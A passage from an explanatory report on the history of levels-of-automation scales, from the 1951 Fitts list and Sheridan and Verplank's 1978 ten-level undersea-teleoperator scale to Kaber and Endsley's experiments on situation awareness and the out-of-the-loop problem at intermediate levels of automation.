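# Levels-of-automation scales and the AI autonomy levels that followed them, 1978 to 2026

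## What a scale of automation ranks

A scale of automation is an ordered list of ways to divide a task between a person and a machine. It runs from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. The ranks in between describe arrangements such as a computer that proposes an action and waits for approval. Engineers and psychologists have drawn up these scales since 1978, when a report on undersea robots set out ten levels. Later scales cover military drones, spacecraft, cars and, most recently, AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user.

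This report covers how far the later scales derive from the earlier ones and what researchers have learned about people who work at intermediate levels, where human and machine share the work. A citation or an adapted table is evidence of borrowing, but two scales can also look alike because their authors faced the same problem.

Automation means that a machine performs all or part of a function that a person did or could do, as when an autopilot holds an aircraft at a set altitude. Autonomy is how far a system operates without human involvement. A pocket calculator automates arithmetic completely but has almost no autonomy, because it does nothing until somebody presses a key.

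### The Fitts list

Function allocation is the engineering term for deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. Research on it began with Fitts (1951), *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, a report that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited and wrote with nine colleagues. One chapter contains eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the day. Engineers call these the Fitts list, or MABA–MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

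| People did better in 1951 at | Machines did better in 1951 at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Keeping a very large store of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
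| Inductive reasoning | Highly complex operations, with many different things going on at once |
| Judgment | |

De Winter and Dodou (2011) point out in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that Fitts and his colleagues were more careful than a designer who takes their list literally. Such a designer would automate every function in the right-hand column and leave the rest to people. Fitts and his colleagues wrote in 1951 that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build, and they named cost, training, equipment maintenance and the upkeep of human skills as things a designer might have to consider.

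De Winter and Dodou collect sixty years of objections to dividing work by comparing people with machines. Some tasks suit neither, and others suit both equally well, so the comparison does not settle who should do them. William Rouse asked in 1994 why a function should belong strictly to one performer when either could often manage it. From the 1960s onward, other critics saw a paradox in the method. Once an engineer can describe a human function exactly enough to compare it with a machine's, someone can in principle build a machine to perform it, so the method ultimately leaves no role for the person. Fitts had seen this paradox by 1962, when he also called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

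De Winter and Dodou defend the list by arguing that the human column consists largely of abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, so the comparison never implied that machines could simply replace people. That defence holds only while those abilities resist mechanisation. They grant that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers by 2011, and that computers could beat people at face recognition and lip-reading under some conditions. Considerably more of the column has been mechanised since. Their argument is stronger when they treat the list as a description of practice, because designers do tend to automate routine work first and leave diagnosis and planning to people.

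### When the person has to take over

An all-or-nothing division also creates a practical problem when a machine runs the routine work of an air traffic control centre and then breaks down. The 1951 authors urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor a complex automatic machine and step in when it fails. They argued that a controller cannot decide sensibly in an emergency without a grasp of the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it.

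Psychologists now call this grasp situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. A controller with situation awareness notices two aircraft on the screen, realises that they are flying at the same height on converging paths, and expects them to meet in four minutes. A controller who has spent the past hour watching a machine keep aircraft apart may notice the same two aircraft but need most of those four minutes to work out that they are going to meet.

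Skill can fade along with awareness. A pilot who relies too heavily on the autopilot, the 1951 report noted, may lose some ability to fly by hand. Later writers call this combined loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop problem, which makes people slow or poor at taking over from automation. The loop is the control loop, the repeated cycle of measuring a state, comparing it with a goal and acting. Experimenters later tried to measure the problem in the laboratory. It may not require full automation. De Winter and Dodou quote a 1998 panel on air traffic control, which warned that controllers who relied on a computer's advice about aircraft conflicts could lose their skill at resolving them.

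Fitts and his colleagues wanted people to have active tasks, because activity keeps them alert and in practice. They also sketched four roles that a human operator might have in future air traffic control:

1. none in direct control, with the system fully automatic;
2. monitoring an automatic system;
3. performing the critical functions while semi-automatic equipment does the rest;
4. holding primary control, with machines to analyse, transmit and display data.

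Three of the four are intermediate levels, and the list predates the ten-level scale by 27 years. But the similarity is weak evidence that the scale was derived from the list. De Winter and Dodou complain that the report never received credit for anticipating such ideas, and quote a remark that researchers cite it far more often than they read it.

### Supervisory control and the delay to the Moon

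Communication delays over long distances gave engineers another reason to want something between manual and automatic control. When Apollo astronauts spoke to Houston from the Moon, almost three seconds passed before they heard an acknowledgment, according to ASU News' *New virtual approach to science in space* (2017). An operator on Earth steering a mechanical arm on the Moon would see the effect of each hand movement after about the same delay. Operators who keep correcting from an out-of-date picture tend to overshoot, then correct the overshoot too late.

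William Ferrell, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found in the 1960s that people can work through such a delay if they change their method. They make one movement without feedback, stop, wait to see the result, and then make the next. McCandlish (1967) recalls in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* that some had previously supposed a delay would make remote manipulation impossible. Waiting D seconds after each of N moves adds N × D seconds to a task. Forty moves with a three-second delay therefore add two minutes, and a delicate job may need many more than forty moves.

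Nobody can shorten D, so the remaining option is to reduce N. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) considered how to design manipulators that could do complicated work on the Moon and beyond on command from Earth. Thomas Sheridan, Ferrell's colleague at MIT, later co-wrote the ten-level scale. In a conference paper also from 1967, *Supervisory Control of Manipulation*, the two proposed taking the operator out of the immediate control loop. The operator would set subgoals from time to time, and a small computer beside the remote arm would run the loop until the arm reached each one.

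Their laboratory had a working version, a mechanical hand with touch sensors that was controlled by commands entered on a typewriter. An operator could tell the hand to move left until it had travelled 40 units or either of two named sensors touched something. The computer checked the sensors itself, so with the hand on the Moon, no signal would have had to travel between it and the operator until the movement was over. The same conference volume contained a rival scheme that also divided the task between person and machine, but in which the manipulator learned habitual movements from experience and the operator overrode the wrong ones instead of commanding each movement.

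McCandlish tested the commanding arrangement in a simulation. Operators used two knobs and a bank of switches to steer a pair of fingers on a computer screen, pick up a block and put it in a hole. They could do this by hand or use three automatic routines, one to grasp and lift the block, one to find the hole, and one to lower and release the block. While a routine ran, the operator's steering had no effect, but the operator could switch the routine off at any moment. When there was a delay in the link, people who used the routines sent fewer commands. The gain in speed was less clear. McCandlish judged that the routines did more to ease the perceptual burden than to shorten the task, and supervising took more training than direct control. Operators also tended to want a view of the scene while a routine ran, to reassure themselves that it was doing what they had intended. This was one easy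 task in an early simulation, so it establishes little about how large the benefit is.

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a computer, monitors it and intervenes at intervals while the computer controls the process. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the name to the way a manager deals with staff, who turn general directives into detailed actions and send back summaries. They divide the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. In the strict sense, the computer must close its own control loop, acting on fresh information from its sensors. A looser sense also covers computers that only process data for display, or that convert a brief command into detailed movements without immediate feedback. Their simplest example of supervisory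 control is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to stop the doors from closing.

Supervisory control was originally meant to deal with signal delay, but it also helps when there is none. Sheridan observes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that, to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object, a remote arm may have to react faster than a distant person can. That is why the idea spread to aircraft, power stations and factories, where signals don't travel far enough to cause long delays.

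### Capability, authority and duty

A scale might rank the ways a person and a computer share a task by capability, authority or duty. Capability is what the machine can do, authority is what it may do without a person's approval, and duty is what the person must still do or answer for. Beller, Flemisch and colleagues draw a similar distinction between ability, authority and responsibility in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, with control as a fourth concept.

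These properties need not rise together, as nuclear power stations of the early 1980s show. Sheridan and Hennessy describe how an extreme abnormality electronically triggered the main safeguards, which inserted boron rods into the reactor and pumped in coolant at high pressure. Such a trigger needs very little intelligence, since it essentially only has to detect that a measurement has passed a limit, yet it had the authority to intervene in a reactor without human approval. Sheridan and Hennessy also describe a far more capable computer with an internal model of the plant, which could help diagnose a failure, simulate the effects of a proposed action and suggest alternatives. A designer can limit such a computer to giving advice, with no authority to operate the plant.

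There are sound reasons for this seemingly backward arrangement. In a severe emergency, waiting for a person may be more dangerous than letting the machine act, and engineers can check a simple trigger more thoroughly than an elaborate model. The common view in 1984 was that people still made better decisions than any computer in unusual situations, partly because engineers could not write down all the criteria that mattered. Whether or not that view still holds for a given plant, the advisory computer does not gain authority just by becoming more capable, because somebody has to grant it that authority.

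After the safeguards fired, the operators had to take the follow-up actions, and they managed less threatening failures entirely by themselves. To do this they needed to know what state the plant was in, which is hard to establish in a system with many layers of automatic control. Sheridan and Hennessy note that the layers hide detail from the supervisor, which is convenient during normal running but makes it difficult to see what is wrong during a fault.

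Some authors, including Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, rank capability alone. They treat an agent's autonomy as the set of algorithms it can perform. More commonly, autonomy depends on how little a person is involved. A robot that could cross a building unaided but must ask permission at every door would rank high by their definition and low by the more common one.

Many scales mix the three properties in a single rank. The second of the 1951 roles, automatic control with human monitoring, implies for example that the machine can run the system, that it may do so without asking, and that a person has to keep watch. Engineers can test the machine's ability, and whoever is in charge can grant or withdraw its permission, but a designer can assign the duty to keep watch to a person who is unable to fulfil it. A system design text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) calls it a common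 observation that people are poor watchkeepers, and draws the once radical conclusion that machines should monitor people instead.

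## The ten-level scale for undersea robots, 1978

The supervisory control that Ferrell and Sheridan had proposed for the Moon also suited the sea floor, where people could work, but at considerable risk. From March 1977 to June 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank studied the undersea problem at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory for the US Office of Naval Research. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is mostly a review of underwater tasks, sensors, mechanical arms, programming languages and what researchers knew about human operators. A teleoperator is a vehicle or arm with its own sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance. The ten-level scale is a small part of the 188-page report.

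### Divers, submersibles and cheap computers

Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at a rate that Sheridan and Verplank found alarming. Divers were also near the limits of how deep they could go and what they could do there. Murky water added to the danger by slowing their work, so they spent longer on the bottom and needed longer to decompress. A crewed submersible protects the people inside, but its pressure hull and life support make it far more expensive than the same vehicle without a crew.

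Around 1970, divers were more manoeuvrable and dexterous than work vehicles and had a better sense of touch. By 1978 the gap was narrowing. Uncrewed vehicles were getting smaller, television cameras could work in less light than the human eye needs, and sonic imaging could penetrate water too cloudy for eyes or cameras. But the vehicles' arms were still slow and clumsy compared with human hands, and operators had to cope with delayed, noisy signals and with vehicles that faced a different way from them.

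Some underwater jobs are the same every time, and a fixed machine can do them, but many others vary. An intelligent, fully autonomous robot might have handled those, but Sheridan and Verplank judged that no such robot existed and that nobody knew enough to build one. They also favoured conservative designs because failures at sea are costly.

Computers were becoming smaller and cheaper, so Sheridan and Verplank proposed adding modest computer help to teleoperators while people kept at least the higher-level planning and decisions. They expected computers to take over more human functions in the long run. But they thought this would place heavier demands on the remaining human functions, so good communication between people and computers would matter more as computers improved.

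### The ten levels and the nut

The MIT laboratory was building a manipulator system called SUPERMAN, and one of its sample programs took a nut off a bolt. The operator guided the arm to the nut and recorded the position. The computer then gripped the nut with a set force, turned it half a turn and pulled. If the arm met more than a certain resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm moved back, opened its jaws and started again. Otherwise, the nut was free and the program ended. The program stored its positions relative to the starting point, so it could work on a nut at any angle. A second program dropped the nut in a box, and the operator could join the two and run them with one button.

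Suppose the arm has just made a half turn and sensed resistance. It could turn again, take a fresh grip, pull harder, or stop because the thread may have seized. The table paraphrases the ten levels of 1978 and applies each to that choice. The right-hand column is illustrative, because SUPERMAN did not offer all ten arrangements. Where the computer "decides", it follows a programmer's rules.

| Level | Arrangement in 1978 | What happens at the nut |
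|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The operator studies the camera picture, settles on another half turn and commands it |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer lists all four moves, and the operator picks one |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and recommends one, which the human may ignore | The computer lists the four moves and marks "turn again", but the operator may choose a fresh grip |
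| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not do it | The screen shows only "turn again", and the operator commands the turn or does something else |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The screen shows "turn again", and the arm turns once the operator presses a button |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the human early enough to stop it | The computer announces the turn, waits 20 seconds and goes ahead unless the operator presses stop |
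| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The arm turns the nut, and a message then appears on the screen |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks | The arm turns the nut, and the operator has to call up the record to find out |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides that the human should know | The arm turns the nut, and a message appears only if the resistance was unusual |
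| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | The computer decides whether this nut should come off, acts accordingly, and may or may not tell the operator |

Even at Level 1, a machine carries out orders. This makes sense under water, where the operator cannot reach the nut and a machine has to turn it whether the human or the computer makes the decision.

Several variables lie beneath the ranks, and each changes at a different point.

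| Variable | Where it changes |
|---|---|
| Who works out the options | The human at level 1, the computer from level 2 |
| Who selects one | The human at levels 1 to 3, the computer from level 4 |
| Who starts the action | The human at levels 1 to 4, the computer from level 5 |
| Whether the human must agree | Yes up to level 5; at level 6 silence counts as agreement; from level 7 the computer does not ask |
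| Whether the human learns what happened | Always at level 7, on request at level 8, at the computer's discretion at levels 9 and 10 |
| Who decides that there is a job to do | The computer only at level 10 |

These variables mostly describe the machine's authority, and none measures its capability. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, observed that most people would happily run an alarm clock or a washing machine at level 7 or higher, but would want a babysitting robot at level 2 or 1. Owners would give the robot far less authority than the alarm clock, even though it would need far more capability. The variables also largely leave out the human's duties. At level 6, somebody has to be watching when the announcement comes, but the level's definition does not require that.

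### One decision at a time

Each level of the scale covers a single action, from the options for it to the report on it, although people often use the levels to label a whole machine, as in "a level 6 system". In *自動化レベル* (Japanese for "levels of automation"), Toshiyuki Inagaki (2018), an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, divides human work into perceiving, understanding the situation, choosing an action and carrying it out. Inagaki explains that the scale was about how far a machine could support or take over the last two. It therefore has no level for a machine that only gathers or interprets data, an omission that the four stages published in 2000 addressed.

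The nut program shows why a single label for a whole machine fails, since SUPERMAN was near the bottom of the scale for one decision and near the top for another within the same minute. The operator alone decides whether to remove a particular nut and presses a button, and the computer carries out the decision, which is level 1 in the 1978 wording. The computer then decides whether the nut has come free by comparing a force with a threshold, and acts on the answer without asking. That decision is at level 7 or above, depending on what appears on the operator's screen.

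Averaging a machine's levels can misrepresent how much control the operator has. If a machine makes half its decisions at level 4 and half at level 8, the average is level 6, which lets the operator veto every action. But this machine waits for the operator to act in half the cases and offers no veto in the rest.

### Sharing control and trading it

Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished between sharing and trading control. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time. They trade control when the person hands a task over completely or takes it back.

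Within shared control, the computer can extend the operator's abilities or relieve the operator of some of the work. An arm that scaled down the operator's hand movements would extend the operator's abilities by allowing finer adjustments than an unaided hand can make. If the computer kept the grip on the nut steady while the operator steered, it would relieve the operator of part of the work.

When the operator and the computer trade control, the computer can either back up the operator or replace them. A backup computer takes over if the operator fails. For example, it might release the jaws if the operator is about to shear the bolt. The nut program replaces the operator for as long as it runs.

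Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, apply the distinction between shared and traded control to Patriot, the US Army's air defence missile system. An operator who switches Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic mode to engage a ballistic missile is trading control. Following Sheridan's later books, they note that with shared control the designer has to decide which tasks go to the person and which to the computer, while with traded control the hard part is deciding when to hand control over and when to take it back. They also mention a cooperative form in which either party begins an action and the other refines it.

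Trading control between humans and computers can carry high stakes. In both Gulf wars, the Patriot missile system successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. But Hawley and colleagues also report an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, especially in the second war, which they attribute to misclassified radar tracks.

Taking back control can be awkward even when nobody is in danger. A SUPERMAN operator could interrupt a program by pulling on the control handle or pressing a stop button. In one manual mode, the remote arm copied the position of a master arm in the operator's hand. While a program ran, only the remote arm moved, so their positions no longer matched when the operator took over. The designers had to add a transition state to the software to handle this mismatch.

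None of the ten levels describes shared control in this sense, such as when an operator steers the arm while the computer regulates its grip. The levels arrange the steps of a decision in sequence, so that somebody proposes, somebody approves and somebody acts.

Sheridan and Verplank acknowledged that there was no quantitative theory to match their taxonomy of sharing and trading control. They valued the taxonomy because it had helped them think through which forms of computer assistance to build into an experimental system. It could not predict how much faster a job would go if the operator traded control, or how long the operator would need to take it back.

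In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan later tested SUPERMAN, a system in which the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the computer the well-defined ones. Supervisory control improved performance in most cases, which supports the proposal to add computer help to teleoperators. The result is more favourable than that of McCandlish's 1967 simulation, in which the gain in speed was unclear. Brooks and Sheridan didn't compare the ten levels, so their result doesn't show that any one level is better than its neighbours.

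### The shorter wording

The version of the scale that most people now quote differs from the 1978 table. It appeared in a 2000 paper by Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, but it is older. The National Research Council printed nearly the same wording in 1997 and credited it to a 1987 publication by Sheridan, and Hawley and colleagues adapted their version from Sheridan's 1992 book. So Sheridan, who co-wrote the original scale, reworded it over a number of years.

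Levels 5, 7, 8 and 9 came through with little change. Others shifted in meaning.

| Level | 1978 report | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human decides everything, then hands over to the computer to carry it out | The computer gives no help, and the human does everything |
| 3 | The computer recommends one of the options | The computer narrows the options down to a few |
| 6 | The computer leaves ample time to stop the action | The computer allows a restricted time for a veto |
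| 10 | The computer decides whether to act and whether to tell the human | The computer decides everything and ignores the human |

The change at level 1 turned a scale for remote manipulators into a general one. A clerk who adds up figures on paper is at level 1 in the later, shorter version but does not fit the 1978 table, where a machine always carries out the work. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) distinguishes the two versions. It describes the lowest levels of the 1978 scale as those where the human does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision, and it reproduces the later wording in a separate table.

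The difference between the two versions at level 3 matters more to anyone comparing experiments, because two researchers could both report results for "level 3" after testing different kinds of machine. A program that gives the operator a shortlist of three moves without recommending any of them is at level 3 in the shorter version. In the 1978 table it is at level 2, because it has worked out options but suggested none. A program that shows every possible move and highlights one is at level 3 in the 1978 table, but combines levels 2 and 4 in the shorter version.

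Modern summaries often blend the versions. A slide in The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020) attributes its ten levels to the 1978 report and follows that report's order for most of them. But at level 1 the human performs the entire task, as in the shorter version. The next slide reduces the scale to seven arrangements and leaves out the one in which the computer decides whether to inform the human.

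The idea may be older than the 1978 table. Inagaki mentions that engineers also used it when they considered how to control the Apollo lunar lander. The last Apollo landing was in 1972, so if he is right, some form of the idea existed at least six years before the report.

### Level 6.5

In 1998 Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and Neville Moray added level 6.5 to the scale, at which the computer tells the human what it is about to do and then does it, without offering a veto. Inagaki argues that the missing level was important in both theory and practice.

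Level 6.5 is useful when there is no time to wait for an answer but acting without warning would confuse people. If the bolt is about to snap, the computer has to open the jaws at once. At level 6 it would announce this and wait, and the bolt might break in the meantime. At level 7 it would open the jaws before telling the operator, who would see the arm let go for no apparent reason. At level 6.5 the operator hears "releasing" just before the jaws open and can at least make sense of what follows.

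Aircraft have systems on both sides of the gap between levels 6 and 7. At level 6, some airliners respond to a loss of cabin pressure with a warning and a countdown, then leave their course and descend rapidly unless the crew cancels the warning or takes control. At level 7, a system on one type of twin-engined aircraft detects unequal thrust during take-off and moves the rudder by itself. The pedals move too, so that the pilots can feel what it is doing. The collision avoidance system used to tell pilots to climb or descend. A newer form passes its instructions to the autopilot and needs no human intervention, and Inagaki has placed it at level 6.5 or higher.

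The difference between levels 6 and 6.5 depends on how fast people react. The operator has a real veto only if the time between the computer's announcement and its action is long enough to notice the announcement, judge it and press stop. The 1978 wording of level 6 required this, since the warning had to leave ample time, but the shorter wording requires only some restricted time. A machine that gives two seconds' notice to an operator who needs five therefore meets the shorter definition of level 6 but in practice works at level 6.5. An operator who has fallen out of the loop will tend to need longer, so the same machine may move from one level to the other during a shift.

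### Whether the levels form a ranking

A scale is ordinal if each rank has more of some quantity than the rank below it, even if the steps are unequal. From level 1 to level 7, that quantity could be the computer's authority over the action. The human gives up, in turn, finding the options, selecting one, starting the action, approving it, and being able to stop it. At level 7, as the National Research Council points out, the operator learns what the automation has done but cannot influence the decision.

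After that, the human has no authority over the action left to give up. At levels 7, 8 and 9, the computer chooses the same turn of the nut and makes it in the same way, and only the report to the operator differs. The human has equally little influence over that single decision at all three levels, so the ranking continues only if being informed counts as involvement.

Reports to the operator are worth counting in the scale because few jobs consist of one decision, and a report on the last action allows the operator to do something about the next. An operator at level 7 who reads that the arm has turned the nut the wrong way can stop the program before it tightens the nut further. At level 8 the operator has to suspect a problem before asking about it, and at level 9 the computer's own rules determine whether the operator is told of the mistake. The National Research Council adds that people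 may monitor an action they cannot change because it affects other parts of the system. Levels 7 to 9 therefore rank the human's chance of correcting the machine over a series of actions. But this defence extends the scale beyond the single decision to which the other levels apply.

If informing does count, the ten levels are in a consistent order, because no variable moves back towards the human as the levels in the 1978 table rise. But the table leaves out many possible arrangements. Five variables with only two settings each would give 32 combinations, many of them absurd but some not. One machine might ask permission for every action and never report the result, while another might act without permission and always report. The first leaves the human with more authority but less information, so neither is plainly the more automated. The scale puts them at levels 5 and 7 because it ranks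 by permission first, though someone investigating an accident might care more about the missing reports. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), objects more broadly to using a single dimension.

The scale has a veto before the action at level 6 and a report after it at level 7, but no level depends on whether the human can interrupt the action partway through. That ability mattered in the MIT laboratory, where SUPERMAN's operators could stop a program while it was running, as McCandlish's could in 1967. The omission hardly matters for a missile launch, because there may be little left to stop once the missile has gone. But unscrewing a nut takes many half turns, and an operator who can halt the arm after any of them has much more control than "level 7" suggests.

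## First experiments on intermediate levels, 1983 to 2004

Sheridan and Verplank gave designers ten levels to choose from but little reason to prefer one to another. Research on process control, the running of plants such as chemical works and power stations, gave designers a reason to consider the middle of the scale. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that taking away the easy parts of an operator's job can make the difficult parts harder.

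### What automation leaves to the operator

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described designers who consider operators unreliable and try to eliminate them. These designers automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

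Taking over requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output smoothly with very few actions, whereas a novice makes the output swing above and below the target. An expert whose skills have faded after a long spell of monitoring may handle the plant like a novice. Bainbridge adds that this operator will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Something is usually wrong when a person has to take over, so an operator who is out of practice faces a task that demands unusual skill.

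Knowledge also fades when people seldom use it, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by trying things and seeing the results. Some people worried that automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would have no chance to acquire. Operators also need time to build situation awareness, and a sudden failure leaves them none. In manually controlled plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

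Laboratory studies had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display on which very little happens. Designers can add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. They can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The problem is deeper when designers install a computer because it makes better decisions than people, then ask a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the computer works faster and considers more variables, so the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

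A good automatic controller may also hide the fault that the person is watching for. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a gradual engine failure. The pilot was unaware of the problem while the autopilot was compensating. When it stopped, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

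### Why partial automation looked like a remedy

Bainbridge argued that, paradoxically, only someone who is actively controlling a process can do the job that automation leaves to the operator. One remedy is practice, either at the real controls for a short time each shift or on a simulator, but a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Operators of the most reliable plants may need the most training because they get the least practice at work.

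The other solution is to keep the person in control of the process, with a computer to help. Bainbridge thought the Fitts list was no longer a sufficient guide to this, because it doesn't cover how the person and computer work together or how the person stays skilled and motivated. An intermediate level of automation seemed to address both, because an operator who still chooses each action has to keep track of what the plant is doing, and one who still carries out the actions gets practice at the controls.

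At intermediate levels where people follow a computer's advice, Bainbridge expected them to react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and to get no practice in thinking about the plant. In one study that Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. In another, people did better by hand when controlling one simple thing, but better with an autopilot in a complicated cockpit simulator. Experiments therefore still had to establish which parts of a task a person needs to keep.

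### A navigation task and a failed adviser

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, compared five levels on a navigation task. They gave people an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to do the work of a specialist. At the lowest level, people decided without it. At the next three levels, it recommended an option, acted if the person consented, or acted unless the person objected. At the highest level, it decided and acted alone. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

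Automation lowered participants' situation awareness, and low awareness was associated with slow decisions after the automation failed. Participants still perceived the relevant facts but understood less of what they meant. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control the person had kept, which supported the case for intermediate levels.

Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including lapses of vigilance, excessive trust in the expert system and changes in the feedback people received. They thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who only checks a recommendation can read every figure on the screen without having to work out how the figures relate. This explanation is consistent with Bainbridge's doubts about computer advice. But each higher level gave the expert system a larger share of the whole decision, so comparing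 the levels could not show which part of the work people most needed to keep.

### Ten levels built from four roles

Endsley and David Kaber, an industrial engineer, divided a control task into four roles: monitoring the displays to see the system's state, generating options or strategies, selecting one, and implementing it. For each role, they asked whether the human, the computer or both should perform it. Kaber and Endsley list the ten resulting levels as follows:

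| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action Support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
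| 7. Rigid System | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Endsley and Kaber intended the taxonomy for piloting, air traffic control, advanced manufacturing and teleoperation, where operators must divide their attention among several tasks and have little time. Kaber, Onal and Endsley brought the approach back to remote manipulation in a 2000 study of telerobots.

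Kaber and Endsley cite the 1978 scale as an earlier set of levels, but they changed what the levels describe. Their taxonomy has no separate role for approving an action or reporting it, so levels 7, 8 and 9 of the 1978 scale would all fall on the same row. It adds monitoring, which the 1978 scale leaves out, and allows human and computer to perform a role jointly. It also uses "supervisory control" more narrowly than Sheridan did, for one level at which the computer does everything except part of the monitoring.

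The levels are also less strictly ordered than in 1978, because moving up a level sometimes returns work to the human. The human takes back part of the implementing at level 4, the selecting at level 7, and part of the generating at level 8.

This helps experimenters, because some levels differ in only one role. Batch Processing, Decision Support and Rigid System differ only in who generates the options. The human does so in Batch Processing, human and computer both do in Decision Support, and the computer does in Rigid System. Decision Support, Blended Decision Making and Automated Decision Making differ only in who selects an option. The exception is monitoring, which human and computer share at every level from 2 to 9, so experimenters cannot measure the effect of automating it by comparing those levels.

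### The target experiment of 1999

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested all ten levels with 30 university students. Kaber and Endsley had described the same experiment two years earlier. The students watched coloured boxes of various sizes move at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. They gained rewards for eliminating boxes and incurred penalties for boxes that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, and a half-finished elimination earned nothing, so the students had to plan which ones to eliminate.

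The level of automation determined how students did the task. At Action Support, for instance, a student picked boxes one at a time. At Batch Processing, the student queued the boxes and the computer worked through them.

Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to do everything by hand for one minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked the student what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next. This method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), compares people's answers with the true state of the simulation instead of asking them how aware they feel.

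In normal operation, people benefited most from the computer's help with execution. They dealt with the most boxes at Action Support and Batch Processing, where they did all the planning and the computer did some or all of the execution. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped to generate options, and they did worse when they shared that task with the computer than when either did it alone. Kaber and Endsley suspected that having to generate options overloaded people, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because people did better when they generated all the options themselves. The extra burden may have been comparing their own ideas with the computer's, much as checking the computer was a burden in the study that Bainbridge cited.

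The number of boxes that reached the centre was highest under Manual Control and lowest under Rigid System, where the computer generates the options alone, and Automated Decision Making, where human and computer generate them together. Joint generation therefore did not do worse on every measure. A designer who cared mainly about overlooked tasks would rank the levels differently from one who cared about the number of tasks handled. Who selected the option made little difference to performance on either measure.

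People recovered better from a failure if they had been helping to carry out the actions. Those working at Batch Processing or Automated Decision Making took longest to regain control and handled fewer boxes once they had it. At both levels, people queued boxes in advance, and the experimenters concluded that they were thinking about future boxes and missed what was happening at that moment, including the failure. Batch Processing was thus among the worst levels after a failure, although it was among the best while the automation worked. Action Support also did well in normal operation, but people using it still helped carry out the actions.

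The awareness results are harder to reconcile with the idea that people lose awareness of a task as they do less of it. Comprehension was the only measure of awareness that differed between levels. People understood the state of the task best at Blended Decision Making, Automated Decision Making, Supervisory Control and Full Automation, where they did not have to select options alone. They understood it better under Full Automation than under Manual Control, the opposite of what Endsley and Kiris had found with the expert system. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to workload, since people who had to plan and select had less time to look at the screen.

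People working at the Automated Decision Making level understood the task relatively well in the trials with questions but recovered poorly in the trials with failures. An operator may therefore know what the boxes are doing without being ready to take over eliminating them.

The sample was small for ten levels. Thirty students had two failure trials each, 60 in all, or an average of six per level. The broad contrast between automated and human implementing draws on several levels, so it is more reliable than the exact position of any one level.

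### Changing the level during the task

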